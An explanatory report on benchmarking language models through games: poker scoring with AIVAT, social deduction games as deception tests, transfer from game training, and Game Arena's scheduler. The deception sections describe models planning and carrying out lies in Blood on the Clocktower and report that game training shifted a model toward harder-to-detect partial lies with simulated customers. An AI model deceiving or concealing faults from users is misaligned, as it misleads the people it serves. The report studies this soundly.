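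With the standard deviation used earlier for Game Arena, a plain win rate over 5,000 hands would have a 95% margin of error of about 32 bb/100, which is too wide to distinguish most of the models. GTO Wizard therefore scores them with AIVAT, which Neil Burch and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper.

AIVAT corrects for lucky cards by comparing what happened with what would have happened on average. Suppose a model and its opponent have each put 100 big blinds into the pot before the last card, no more betting is possible, and the model has a 25% chance of winning. On average, the model loses 50 big blinds. If the right card comes, it wins 100, 150 better than average, so AIVAT subtracts 150 and the score is −50. If the wrong card comes, it loses 100, 50 worse than average, so AIVAT adds 50 and the score is again −50.

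These corrections average zero (0.25 × 150 − 0.75 × 50 = 0), so they favour neither player in the long run. In most hands the betting continues after a card comes, so the software has to estimate what each position is worth. Bad estimates remove less of the luck, but the corrections still average zero over the possible cards.

GTO Wizard AI also adds luck by randomising its choices. If it bluffs a third of the time with a certain hand, the model is lucky when one of those bluffs comes while it holds a strong hand. The evaluators know the program's probabilities, so they can correct for this luck as they do for the cards.

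They also know how the program would have played any other hand. The model can't see the program's cards, so it would have acted the same whatever they were. AIVAT therefore scores the same betting against every hand the program might have held, and weights each hand by how likely the program was to bet that way with it.

GPT-5.4 won 29.05 bb/100 from GTO Wizard AI, but adjusting for luck turned that into a loss of 17.84. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced the win to 5.52. The rest of the adjustment subtracted 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for choices by the program that happened to favour GPT-5.4.

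The corrections for the opponent's choices and hidden cards require a player whose probability of choosing each action is known, so they would not work in a match between two language models. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found that all the corrections together reduced the standard deviation by 68% in a test on no-limit hold'em.

### Every model lost

These are the luck-adjusted results for some of the models and for a few crude strategies that Provost and colleagues ran for comparison:

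| Player | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
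| Folding every hand | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Calling every bet | −241.0 | 13.4 |

GPT-5.3's published result is −16 ± 3, where the 3 is one standard error, so the 95% interval runs from about −22 to −10. It leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only about one standard error of the difference, and the order of the top four could easily be due to chance. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

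GPT-5.3 lost slightly less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, which is a respectable result for a model not built for poker. However, the two matches took place about four years apart, and GTO Wizard AI may have improved in that time. The comparison is also indirect, and GPT-5.3 could still lose to Slumbot if they played each other.

At the other end, Grok 4 did no better than a player who folds every hand, within the margin of error. Turning off GPT-5.4's reasoning lowered its win rate by about 40 bb/100, more than the gap between GPT-5.3 and any other reasoning model in the table except Grok 4. Poker results should therefore list the reasoning setting alongside the model's name.

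### Misread cards and predictable play

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Two cards of the same suit are more valuable because they can make a flush. The mistake usually happened before the flop and then affected the rest of the hand.

The card notation may contribute to the suit errors. The prompt writes the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s", but in poker shorthand "Q9s" means a queen and nine of the same suit. In all five suit errors that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade. If the letter "s" causes the confusion, writing the suits out in full might prevent many of these errors.

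Other errors can't be excused in the same way. With three fives on the table, GPT-4 once concluded that there were five, although a deck has only four. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours, counting the table cards, but wrote that it held a king and a queen and had "complete air" (a worthless hand). *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also describes a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model reasons its way to one action and then takes another.

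The models were also predictable. Facing a raise before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. Provost and colleagues think the models reason about the hand they hold without considering how they would play the other hands they could have.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't punish this, because it doesn't adapt to its opponent. For example, if Iris bluffs exactly a third of the time in the sample hand, Jon loses nothing by calling every bet, but he would lose chips if she noticed and stopped bluffing. The benchmark therefore counts only moves that are bad against a balanced opponent, and a strong player who studied the models could probably beat them by more than the margins in the table.

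### What a better prompt can do

GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still described every major language model as losing in mid-2026. Li and colleagues ran newer models against the same program in April and May. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. The standard errors are around 2.5 to 3, so GPT-5.5's improvement on GPT-5.3 could be due to chance. Both results predate GPT-6 Astra, which led Game Arena's October ratings.

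Changing the prompt helped more than changing the model. Li and colleagues' system, PokerSkill, uses ordinary software to work out what the model holds, what kind of cards are on the table and what can be inferred from the betting so far, then selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. Each type of hand also has a budget for betting and for calling, which shrinks as the bets add up. With a middling pair, for example, the model can call one or two bets before the software recommends folding. The model chooses from the options that remain.

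| Player | Plain prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| The rules without a model | – | −13.2 |

The gains for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a little over two standard errors each. The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is only about one, so it may be luck. In the last row, the software always took the first action on its list. The software alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together lost less than half as much. Much of the improvement probably comes from the software reading the cards correctly, but the model must also contribute some judgement, because the combination did better than the software alone.

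Li and colleagues call this expert-level poker, although all three models still lost. Their system also measures something different from the other tests because human experts made many of the decisions in advance.

### Grok 4's two results

Three models played both on Game Arena in February and against GTO Wizard AI, and they finished in a different order. The last two columns show how they responded on Game Arena when they were the big blind and the opponent raised before the flop, from figures that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published:

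| Model | Game Arena (bb/100) | GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) | Re-raised | Folded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 | 56.7% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 | 12.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 | 6.0% | 43.8% |

Grok 4's style probably explains its fall from first to last. Luck can't, because Grok 4 trails each of the other two models by more than three standard errors against GTO Wizard AI. It re-raises more than half the time, so it must be doing so with many weak hands. That makes money against opponents who fold too often, but a balanced opponent calls or raises back often enough to make it expensive.

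Grok 4 also benefited because Game Arena's February ranking counted chips won rather than matches won. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 bb/100 overall, which raised its rivals' win rates by an average of 10.5 bb/100. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

Game Arena's prompts tell models to play a balanced strategy by default and to depart from it to exploit an opponent's habits. In February, Game Arena also gave models the full record of the match and revealed both players' cards after every hand, including those that ended in a fold, so they could see every bluff. None of this would help against GTO Wizard AI, which has almost no habits to exploit. Stacks were also twice as deep in that test, so a mistake late in a hand can lose more chips.

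Game Arena's result is therefore better evidence of how Grok 4 does against other language models, and GTO Wizard's is better evidence of how soundly it plays.

### Tables with nine or ten players

PokerBattle.ai, the five-day tournament that o3 won in 2025, seated nine models at each table. Each model had a bankroll of $100,000 and played at four tables at once, according to van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with a profit of $33,641 and Grok third with $28,796.

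The winner finished $3,050 ahead of the runner-up, a lead of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands over 3,800 hands, which is far less than the margin of error. In Game Arena's February matches, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each won half of their matches.

Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000 bankroll, almost exactly the amount the top three models won combined. It rarely folded and played more than 60% of its hands, far too many at a nine-player table. The other models adapted by trying to get into pots with it, so the final ranking partly reflects how much each model won from one very weak player.

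Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, found that the better models chose their opening hands much as regular online players do, but made basic errors once the shared cards were dealt. They seldom bluffed on purpose, and many apparent bluffs came from a model misreading its own hand. Provost and colleagues were less impressed by the opening play, but they compared it with a nearly optimal strategy.

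Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) is a larger test, with 17 models and 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Ten of the models first played 100 games of 100 hands each. These games combined ten sets of cards with ten seating plans, so that different models played the same hands. In one case, the result for a pair of aces ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a win of 467, depending on which model held it. Later entrants played at least 50 games each.

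GPT-5.2 came first, as it did on Game Arena. Gemini 3 Flash came third, but only sixth of ten on Game Arena, and the number of players may explain the difference. Folding every hand costs 15 bb/100 with ten players and 75 bb/100 with two, because at a ten-player table each player pays the two blinds only once every ten hands. Waiting for good hands therefore costs much less at a full table. Vals AI describes Gemini 3 Flash as a cautious player that enters few pots. On Game Arena it voluntarily put money in on 69% of its hands, against 96% for GPT-5.2.

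The scoring favours caution as well. Players can't buy more chips during a game, and Vals AI ranks them by their final chip count or how long they last. A model that avoids going broke can therefore place well without winning much.

Grok 4.1 Fast finished close behind GPT-5.2 in the Vals AI test but lost 19.2 bb/100 on Game Arena. Caution doesn't explain the difference, because Grok 4.1 Fast was the most aggressive model in the Vals AI test. Chance may have played a part, since the Vals AI ratings near the top are close. GPT-5.2 has 1,132 points and DeepSeek V3.2 has 1,090. Under the standard settings of TrueSkill, Vals AI's rating system, that gap means GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 in only about 57% of games.

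### Letting models write the player

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had each model write a poker program and improve it over five stages. The programs then played each other in a six-player round-robin. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first, and balanced or aggressive programs generally did better than defensive ones.

OpenAI's models took first place in the other four poker tests, although their leads in PokerBattle.ai and against GTO Wizard AI were small enough to be luck. Husky Hold'em Bench measures a different skill, because each model writes a program that plays for it. A correctly written program never mistakes a spade for a diamond, so it avoids the errors that cost models money when they play the hands themselves. But the model has to put its whole strategy into code before the first hand, so a model that plays poker well but programs badly will lose.

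## What social deduction games show about deception

Google makes a specific safety case for Werewolf but not for poker, although poker also rewards bluffing. Kelly wants to use Werewolf to test whether a model can detect manipulation and to "red-team" its capacity to deceive, which means deliberately probing for a dangerous ability. Kelly calls this research fundamental to building agents that can protect people against bad actors.

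Lying well and detecting lies are both abilities, but the danger a model poses also depends on its tendencies. A model may lie well when a game's rules require it and still never lie to a user. Another may often lie unprompted, but so clumsily that everyone notices. Skill at detecting lies is separate from both the ability and the tendency to lie.

A Werewolf score can measure how well a model deceives and how well it detects deception, relative to the other models in the pool, but not whether it tends to deceive unprompted. Game Arena's prompt makes the model a werewolf and tells it to put its team's victory first, so a model that lies is doing its assigned task. A model that refused to lie would lose, and its low score would look the same as an incompetent model's.

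An overall rating also mixes the two abilities. Clocktower Radio, an independent leaderboard for the related game Blood on the Clocktower, rates Kimi K2.6 at 1747 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1743. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%. Kimi K2.6 played only 34 matches and MiMo-V2.5-Pro only 26, so these differences could be luck.

### Lying as a team

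The most striking evidence that models can deceive comes from Patel's November 2026 benchmark, which uses Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated game than Werewolf. The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players have to find and execute the Demon. Each role has a special power, and many of the good roles provide clues. Some clues are false, either because an evil player has tampered with them or because the rules make them false.

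Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games, about $52 each. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first. It was about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which means it wins about 92% of games between them.

*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the project, adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 580 points above GPT-5.4, released just six months earlier. Blanco also reports that OpenAI's advantage lay in the good role, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly level in the evil role. If so, OpenAI's models lead the ranking, which Patel presents as a test of lying, more because they resist lies than because they tell them well.

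In one of Patel's examples, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. One of the Demon's teammates had a power that would keep working after death, so that teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate. A good player then used a power to check the dead player's role and truthfully announced that it had been evil. This made the false Investigator the most trusted player at the table, and the evil team won.

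In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Claude Opus 4.6 played the good team. The village was close to executing the Demon, but one evil player could become the new Demon if the old one died. Instead of defending the Demon, this player joined the accusers and proposed that, if the game did not end after the execution, the village should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint loses the game for the good team. Killing the Demon normally ends the game, so the proposal sounded fair, and the Saint agreed to it.

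In both games, the private messages or reasoning contain the plan before the model carries it out in public, so the deceptions were deliberate. A win alone would not have shown this, because it could be an accident. The deceptions worked by leading the other players to draw a wrong conclusion from events that really happened. Checking each public statement separately would have caught the false claim to be the Investigator but not the proposal about the Saint.

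Patel selected these games from hundreds, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Patel also found that the models are still limited in long-term strategy and reasoning. Every team consisted of copies of the same model, so the games did not test how well a model conspires with a different one. Blanco reports that the project has published 538 games with each player's full reasoning, which would let other researchers count how often such plans occur and how often they fail.

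### Measuring each lie separately

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly which lies the other players believed, which a count of wins doesn't show. They used the same eight roles as Game Arena. After every public statement, the speaker privately labels it honest or deceptive, and every other living player judges it and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The software then updates each player's running suspicion of the speaker, with a weight of 0.7 on the new score and 0.3 on the previous running score. If Eve's suspicion of Bo is 0.4 and she rates his next remark at 0.9, her new suspicion is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

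Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games and report that werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When observers called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, but they judged only 52% of all statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models lie readily and detect lies only moderately well.

The detection figures are weaker than they look. Speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive, so an observer who called every statement a lie would have been right about 69% of the time. The observers' accusations were correct only slightly more often than that, and their overall accuracy was much lower.

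Part of the problem is that the labels treat leaving out relevant information as deception, so a Seer who keeps a discovery secret for good reasons counts as deceiving the village. By their own labels, villagers were deceptive in 107 of 150 statements (71%) and werewolves in 56 of 74 (76%), a difference that could easily be chance. The test therefore measures how well models agree on a vague label more than how well they spot werewolves.

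Some of the published numbers also conflict. The 31% rate for werewolves doesn't match the 76% in the breakdown by role, which covers 324 statements although the total is supposed to be 7,320. Agarwal and colleagues write that omissions escape notice more easily than inventions, but in their figures the observers flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of honest statements and 40.1% of inventions.

Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games in *WOLF*, villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. A village that guessed at random would win about 23% of games under ordinary rules, so discussion did not visibly help these villages. Gemini 3 Pro's villages won 57% of their games under Game Arena's rules, so the poor detection in *WOLF* is probably due to its models and rules rather than a general limit of language models.

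### When a player wants to look guilty

A village can also do well at Werewolf without understanding anyone's motives. If the werewolves are the only players with a reason to behave oddly, voting for whoever seems most suspicious is a good strategy. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) removes this shortcut by adding a Jester, who wins only by being voted out. The other players then have to work out whether a suspicious player is trying to hide something or get caught.

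Mittal built the game on the *WOLF* software, with ten players: six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal left out the Seer because reliable inspections would let the village avoid the problem. After each debate the players vote, the accused defend themselves, and a final vote removes a player only if a majority of survivors agree.

One model played all ten roles in each game. Mittal ran ten games for each of three models, then another ten in which the Jester could read lessons that the same model had written after earlier games. These are the shares of games that the Jester won:

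| Model | Without lessons | With lessons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 60% |

Mittal's summary gives the Jester's win rate as 60–70%, which holds for four of these six sets. Across all 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. The werewolves won no more than 20% of the games in any set.

The rules could explain some of the Jester's success, since the Jester needs only one successful vote and the village needs two. But the Jester would win only about 23% of games if every vote removed a random player and the werewolves killed at random, so the models did much worse against the Jester than players who ignored the discussion would have.

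The werewolves' behaviour is the clearest sign of a failure to reason about motives. A werewolf knows its partner, so it knows that any other suspicious player is either an innocent villager or the Jester. Voting out a villager helps the werewolves, but voting out the Jester loses them the game immediately. GPT-4.1's werewolves still voted out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games.

Mittal then replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play 11 games. The villagers won all of them, compared with 35% in matching games with the Jester. Such a village would win about 30% of the time by voting randomly, so GPT-4.1's werewolves must have been easy to pick out. Because the same model played both sides, the villagers may have judged the other players well or the werewolves may have lied badly. Either way, the villagers did much worse when a player who acted suspiciously could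 be the Jester instead of a werewolf.

Ten games per set is very few. When Mittal repeated the GPT-4.1 test with about 30 games per condition and randomly assigned roles, the Jester still usually won, but the lessons raised its win rate from 63% to 93%, whereas they had seemed to lower it in the original games. All three models were well behind the best available by mid-2026, and newer ones may handle the Jester better.

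### Training on some games and testing on others

If playing Werewolf well takes a general social skill, a model that learns that skill should also improve at other games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

They trained it on three games in which a minority hides its identity. One was a six-player Werewolf, and in the other two the hidden players have a different secret word from everyone else or are the only ones who know it. Training had two stages:

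1. **Imitation.** The model learned to reproduce the turns of stronger models in 292 games that those models had won.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model took one seat in a game, with fixed copies of its earlier self as teammates and a larger Google model, Gemma-3-27B, as the opposing team. It played each starting position eight times. The training then made the choices from its better results more likely and those from its worse results less likely. The reward depended on whether its team had won, with a penalty for unreadable replies, and no judge rated the conversation.

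He and colleagues then had the model play whole teams against Gemma-3-27B, in the three training games and in three others that it had never practised. Each percentage covers 360 games:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Training games won | Other games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
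| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 rounds | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation improved the model's results only in the three games it had practised. Reinforcement learning also improved its results in unfamiliar games, which is evidence that the model learned something more general than the tactics of those three games.

The size of that general gain is uncertain. The researchers chose the 180-round version partly because it did best on the unfamiliar games, and longer training erased most of the improvement. A second full run scored only 38.1% after 180 rounds, no better than the untrained model. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training finished with an average of 45.8%. All ten beat the imitation stage, but a typical gain seems to be about six points, compared with 15 in the main run.

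The other three games also resemble the training games. In each, a hidden minority tries to pass for the majority, and the players discuss and vote. On a wider set of 17 competitive games, the model's rating rose by 42 points, but the gain came from the hidden-role games. Its results in bluffing games, social-strategy games and simple game-theory problems didn't change significantly. The training therefore taught a skill that carries over between similar games but perhaps not much further.

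### Detection carried over better than deception

He and colleagues also tested the model against an opponent it had never met, Qwen3.8-27B. These are its win rates over all six games, by side:

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After 180 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
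| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

On the majority side, the model improved by about the same amount against both opponents. As a hidden player, it improved by more than 22 points against Gemma-3-27B, the opponent it had trained with, but not at all against the new one. It seems to have learned to deceive Gemma-3-27B in particular. A model's high deception score on any platform could likewise come from tactics that happen to work against the particular opponents it faced.

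Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found similar transfer on the good side. Their trained model won 72% of its 100 games against Kimi-K2.5 and 96% of its 100 games against Qwen3-4B. Even in the games against Qwen3-4B, it scored only 0.638 out of 1 for identifying hidden roles, while others followed its lead on votes about 73% of the time. A village can therefore win nearly every game despite being mediocre at identifying liars, provided that its members vote together.

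Voting together also accounts for much of the improvement that He and colleagues observed. In Werewolf, the share of rounds in which all the villagers voted the same way rose from 35% to 64%, and Seers disclosed their inspections more often. The coordination was sometimes crude. In one game, the Seer remarked that two players were pushing to target a villager named Shirley. The other three villagers repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. This was effective, but it would not pass for social intelligence in an ordinary conversation.

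### Deception outside the game

He and colleagues also ran one test outside games. AI-LieDar is a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal something, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. Another AI model played the human and judged the replies. The results for 290 conversations per version were:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
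| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning led the model to tell fewer outright falsehoods and more partial lies, in which it concealed the problem or answered evasively. The share of truthful answers stayed about the same. The model's play had changed similarly. As a hidden player, it told fewer lies that the game record could disprove, but the share of its speeches that accused someone it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%.

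This test comes closer to measuring a tendency than Werewolf does, because the assistant has a reason to lie but isn't assigned the role of a liar. It suggests that habits from games can spread to other conversations. It doesn't show that useful social skills spread too, since the model became no more truthful and the test didn't measure whether it got better at negotiating or working with people. No humans took part in the games or the conversations. The jump from 33% to 81% is therefore evidence about games, and a claim that game training produces better assistants would need a test of how well the model assists people.

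Researchers have to watch models do ordinary work to learn how often the models deceive without being asked to. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky considers whether AI agents ever say false things on purpose. In experiments, models have written in their reasoning that they intend to lie and then lied, but Tekofsky describes this as rare. False statements that happen to serve the model are more common, and it is often hard to tell whether they are lies or mistakes. A Werewolf ranking doesn't help answer that question, because every werewolf has a known reason to lie.

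### Objections to using games

Models know that Werewolf is a game. This objection has little force against tests of how well they can deceive, because a model that knows lying is allowed has every reason to lie as well as it can. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, argue that games are better than most alternatives because it is surprisingly hard to get models to deceive in an experiment. Researchers often have to force a persona on the model or pressure it to lie, whereas a game leaves it free to choose what to lie about and how. The objection is decisive against tests of a model's tendency to deceive, because lying as part of a game reveals nothing about whether the model would lie outside it.

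A win can also come from the opponents' mistakes. GPT-4.1's perfect record as a village and Qwen3-4B's failure to fool a new opponent both show how much a result depends on the other side. If the whole field shares a weakness, playing more games doesn't help, but using more varied opponents and looking at individual moves does. *WOLF* shows how difficult it is to assess individual moves when models label their own lies, but He and colleagues had a more reliable method. They gave another model each player's secret information, so it could tell a false accusation from an honest error, and discarded any label whose supporting quotation didn't appear in the speech. Researchers could apply the same method to Game Arena's stored games.

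The most serious worry is that practice at deception could itself do harm. One commenter on the February announcement called the addition of Werewolf dangerous because it invites developers to make their models better at lying and manipulation. Ranking models carries little of this risk because it doesn't change them, but the risk arises if developers train their models to rank higher. He et al. acknowledge that hidden-role games reward deception, and recommend that anyone who uses such training outside research monitor how deception changes both in and out of games.

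The AI-LieDar results support that advice. A developer who counted only outright falsehoods would have concluded that the training had made the model more honest, when it had mostly switched to lies that are harder to catch. The results also suggest a safer way to train. The skills that carried over to a new opponent were those of the majority side, so a developer could train a model only as a villager and have fixed opponents do the lying. However, a model that learns to unite a village behind the truth may also become better at uniting people behind a falsehood.

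## The ten-game ranking of November 2026

In February 2026, Game Arena ranked models separately in chess, Werewolf and poker. Its Unified Leaderboard instead combines ten games, including chess and poker but not Werewolf, into a single rating for each model. Plomecka and colleagues describe the leaderboard in their paper of 24 November 2026, which covers 39 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

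| Game | What the players do | What is hidden | Most episodes per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Checkmate the opposing king | Nothing | 40 |
| Checkers | Capture or block all the opponent's pieces | Nothing | 40 |
| Four in a Row | Drop tokens into columns to line up four | Nothing | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines between dots, and score by closing boxes | Nothing | 40 |
| Lines of Action | Bring all one's own pieces together into one connected group | Nothing | 40 |
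| Poker | Play 100 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em | The opponent's cards | 200 |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board with a chain of stones | The opponent's stones, until a player tries to place a stone on one | 40 |
| Bargaining | Divide books, hats and basketballs, or both get nothing | What the items are worth to the other player | 80 |
| Word Association | Give one-word clues that lead a partner to the team's words | Which words belong to which team, from the guesser | 40 |
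| Coin Game | Collect coins with a partner, without talking | The other team's board | 40 |

Word Association and the Coin Game are played in teams of two. Both members of a team are copies of the same model, so each episode is still a match between two models.

Plomecka and colleagues give no reason for leaving out Werewolf, though they name multi-party games among the kinds they want to cover more broadly. They may have left it out because it fits their method badly, but this is an inference. The method reduces every episode to a win, draw or loss for one model against another. A Werewolf game can involve eight different models, and a village victory is a win for six of them over the other two. The organisers could split that result into 12 pairwise wins, but all 12 would come from the same game and would overstate the evidence. The Werewolf ranking that Kelly announced in February avoided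 pairwise scoring by using an equilibrium rating. However, the organisers had also calculated Elo ratings for Werewolf, so the problem can't be insurmountable.

### When a pair has played enough

Thirty-nine models make 741 pairs. Google first planned to run a hundred or more matches per pair, which would take over 74,000 matches for each game and cost about $2.6 million for poker alone. Many of these matches would add little information, because a few are enough to show that a very strong model is better than a very weak one.

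Game Arena therefore uses a scheduler, a program that decides which models should play next. It runs about every four minutes, separately for each game, and works in three steps:

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results so far, which gives every model a strength.
2. For each pair, it calculates how confident it can be about which model is stronger.
3. If that confidence is above 95%, it lowers the number of episodes that the pair is due to play.

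The confidence q depends on the gap d between the two fitted strengths and on the variance V of that gap:

q = Φ(|d|/√V).

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. If two models have the same fitted strength, q is 50%. A lead of 1.64 standard errors gives 95%, and a lead of 2.05 gives 98%.

The third step starts from a base target T, the number of episodes in each seating order. The new target is

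(1 − x³) × T, where x = 20 × (q − 0.95),

rounded down. In the paper's example, T is 100 and q is 98%. Then x is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and x³ is 0.216. The scheduler keeps 78.4% of the target, or 78 episodes. If the pair has already played 60, the scheduler asks for 18 more, and if it has played 78 or more, it asks for none. Poker uses this base target of 100, so a poker pair at 98% confidence would play 156 matches over both seating orders instead of 200.

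Because x is cubed, the target falls slowly at first and then steeply. At 96% confidence it falls only from 100 to 99, but at 99% it falls to 48. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that this formula is a rule of thumb, not the solution to an optimisation problem. The scheduler recalculates the targets as results come in, so a pair that stopped early can resume playing if later games make its order less certain.

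A comparison of two models can also reach high confidence with few games between them if both have played many games against the same opponents. Larger fields provide more common opponents, and in simulations the share of episodes saved rose from 62% with ten models to 76% with 50.

Simulations suggest that the scheduler rarely stops on a lucky streak, even though it checks the score every few minutes and stops once the result looks clear. Among simulated pairs above 95% confidence, it had the order right 99.87% of the time. But the simulated results were generated from the Bradley–Terry model, so they didn't test what happens when real models don't fit its assumption that a single strength describes each player.

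### Savings and a test on recorded games

By November the models had played 147,015 episodes. Playing every scheduled pair up to its limit would have taken 384,200, so the scheduler avoided 61.7% of them. It also reduced the cost of model calls from an estimated $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Chess pairs played an average of 12 games out of a possible 40. Across all the games, pairs of models within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of the episodes they were allowed, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%.

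An error inflated the savings in Word Association and the Coin Game. The scheduler counted each team episode as four results, one for every pairing of a player with an opponent. This halved the calculated standard error, so the scheduler would have assigned roughly 98% confidence to a lead that warranted about 85%, and it stopped pairs too soon. The eight unaffected games saved 61.9% of their episodes, and the overall saving would still have been 53.3% if every pair in the two team games had played to its limit.

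The choice of baseline matters more. The organisers set the limits themselves, and generous limits make any scheduler look economical. A plain round-robin with fewer games per pair would also have saved money, so it is more useful to compare the scheduler with a round-robin of the same size.

Plomecka and colleagues made that comparison using the earlier 18-model chess round-robin. They ran the scheduler on the recorded results. Whenever it scheduled a round between two models, they supplied one of that pair's recorded rounds. They repeated this 200 times with the rounds in different random orders.

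The scheduler stopped after an average of 1,462 of the 6,120 games. It ordered 98.9% of model pairs the same way as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. The top five models were the same in every run with the scheduler and in 54.5% of runs with an even schedule. An even schedule needed about two and a half times as many games to match the scheduler's overall agreement with the full ranking.

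The scheduler did no better at estimating the size of the gaps. Its ratings typically differed from those of the full tournament by 36 points, compared with 34 for even spreading. The tournament's runner-up, which had practically tied with the winner, came first in 77.5% of the runs with the scheduler and 47% with even spreading. The choice of schedule can therefore affect which model ranks first when the top two are nearly tied.

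This is good evidence that the scheduler saves money while largely preserving the order of a chess ranking. The live version updates its confidence less often than the one in the main test, and with less frequent updates the replay saved 68% of the games instead of 76%. Plomecka and colleagues had no complete round-robin for the other nine games, and playing the missing episodes would have cost another $2.37 million.

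The scheduler also reduces the number of episodes needed to add models. The first version of the ranking had 23 models, and 16 more joined later. Each new model plays against the existing field, whose earlier results remain valid. Adding the 16 took 81,636 episodes instead of the 223,160 that the limits allowed.

### Turning ten games into one rating

Averaging the ratings from the ten games would give games with a wide spread of ratings far more influence than others. The chess ratings span 1,648 points from first to last, but the bargaining ratings span only 317. Pooling all the episodes would instead give too much weight to poker and bargaining, which together account for about 40% of them.

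The Unified Leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry strength to each model from the individual results across all ten games. Each result has a weight of one divided by the number of episodes in its game, so each of the ten games has a total weight of one. A single chess result counts for 1/8,838 and a poker match for 1/29,932, so one chess result has as much weight as 3.4 poker matches.

These are the leaders and some of the other models discussed earlier. The costs are adjusted for the differences in cost between games:

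| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games played | Cost per turn (US cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2–431.6 | 9 | 27.74 |
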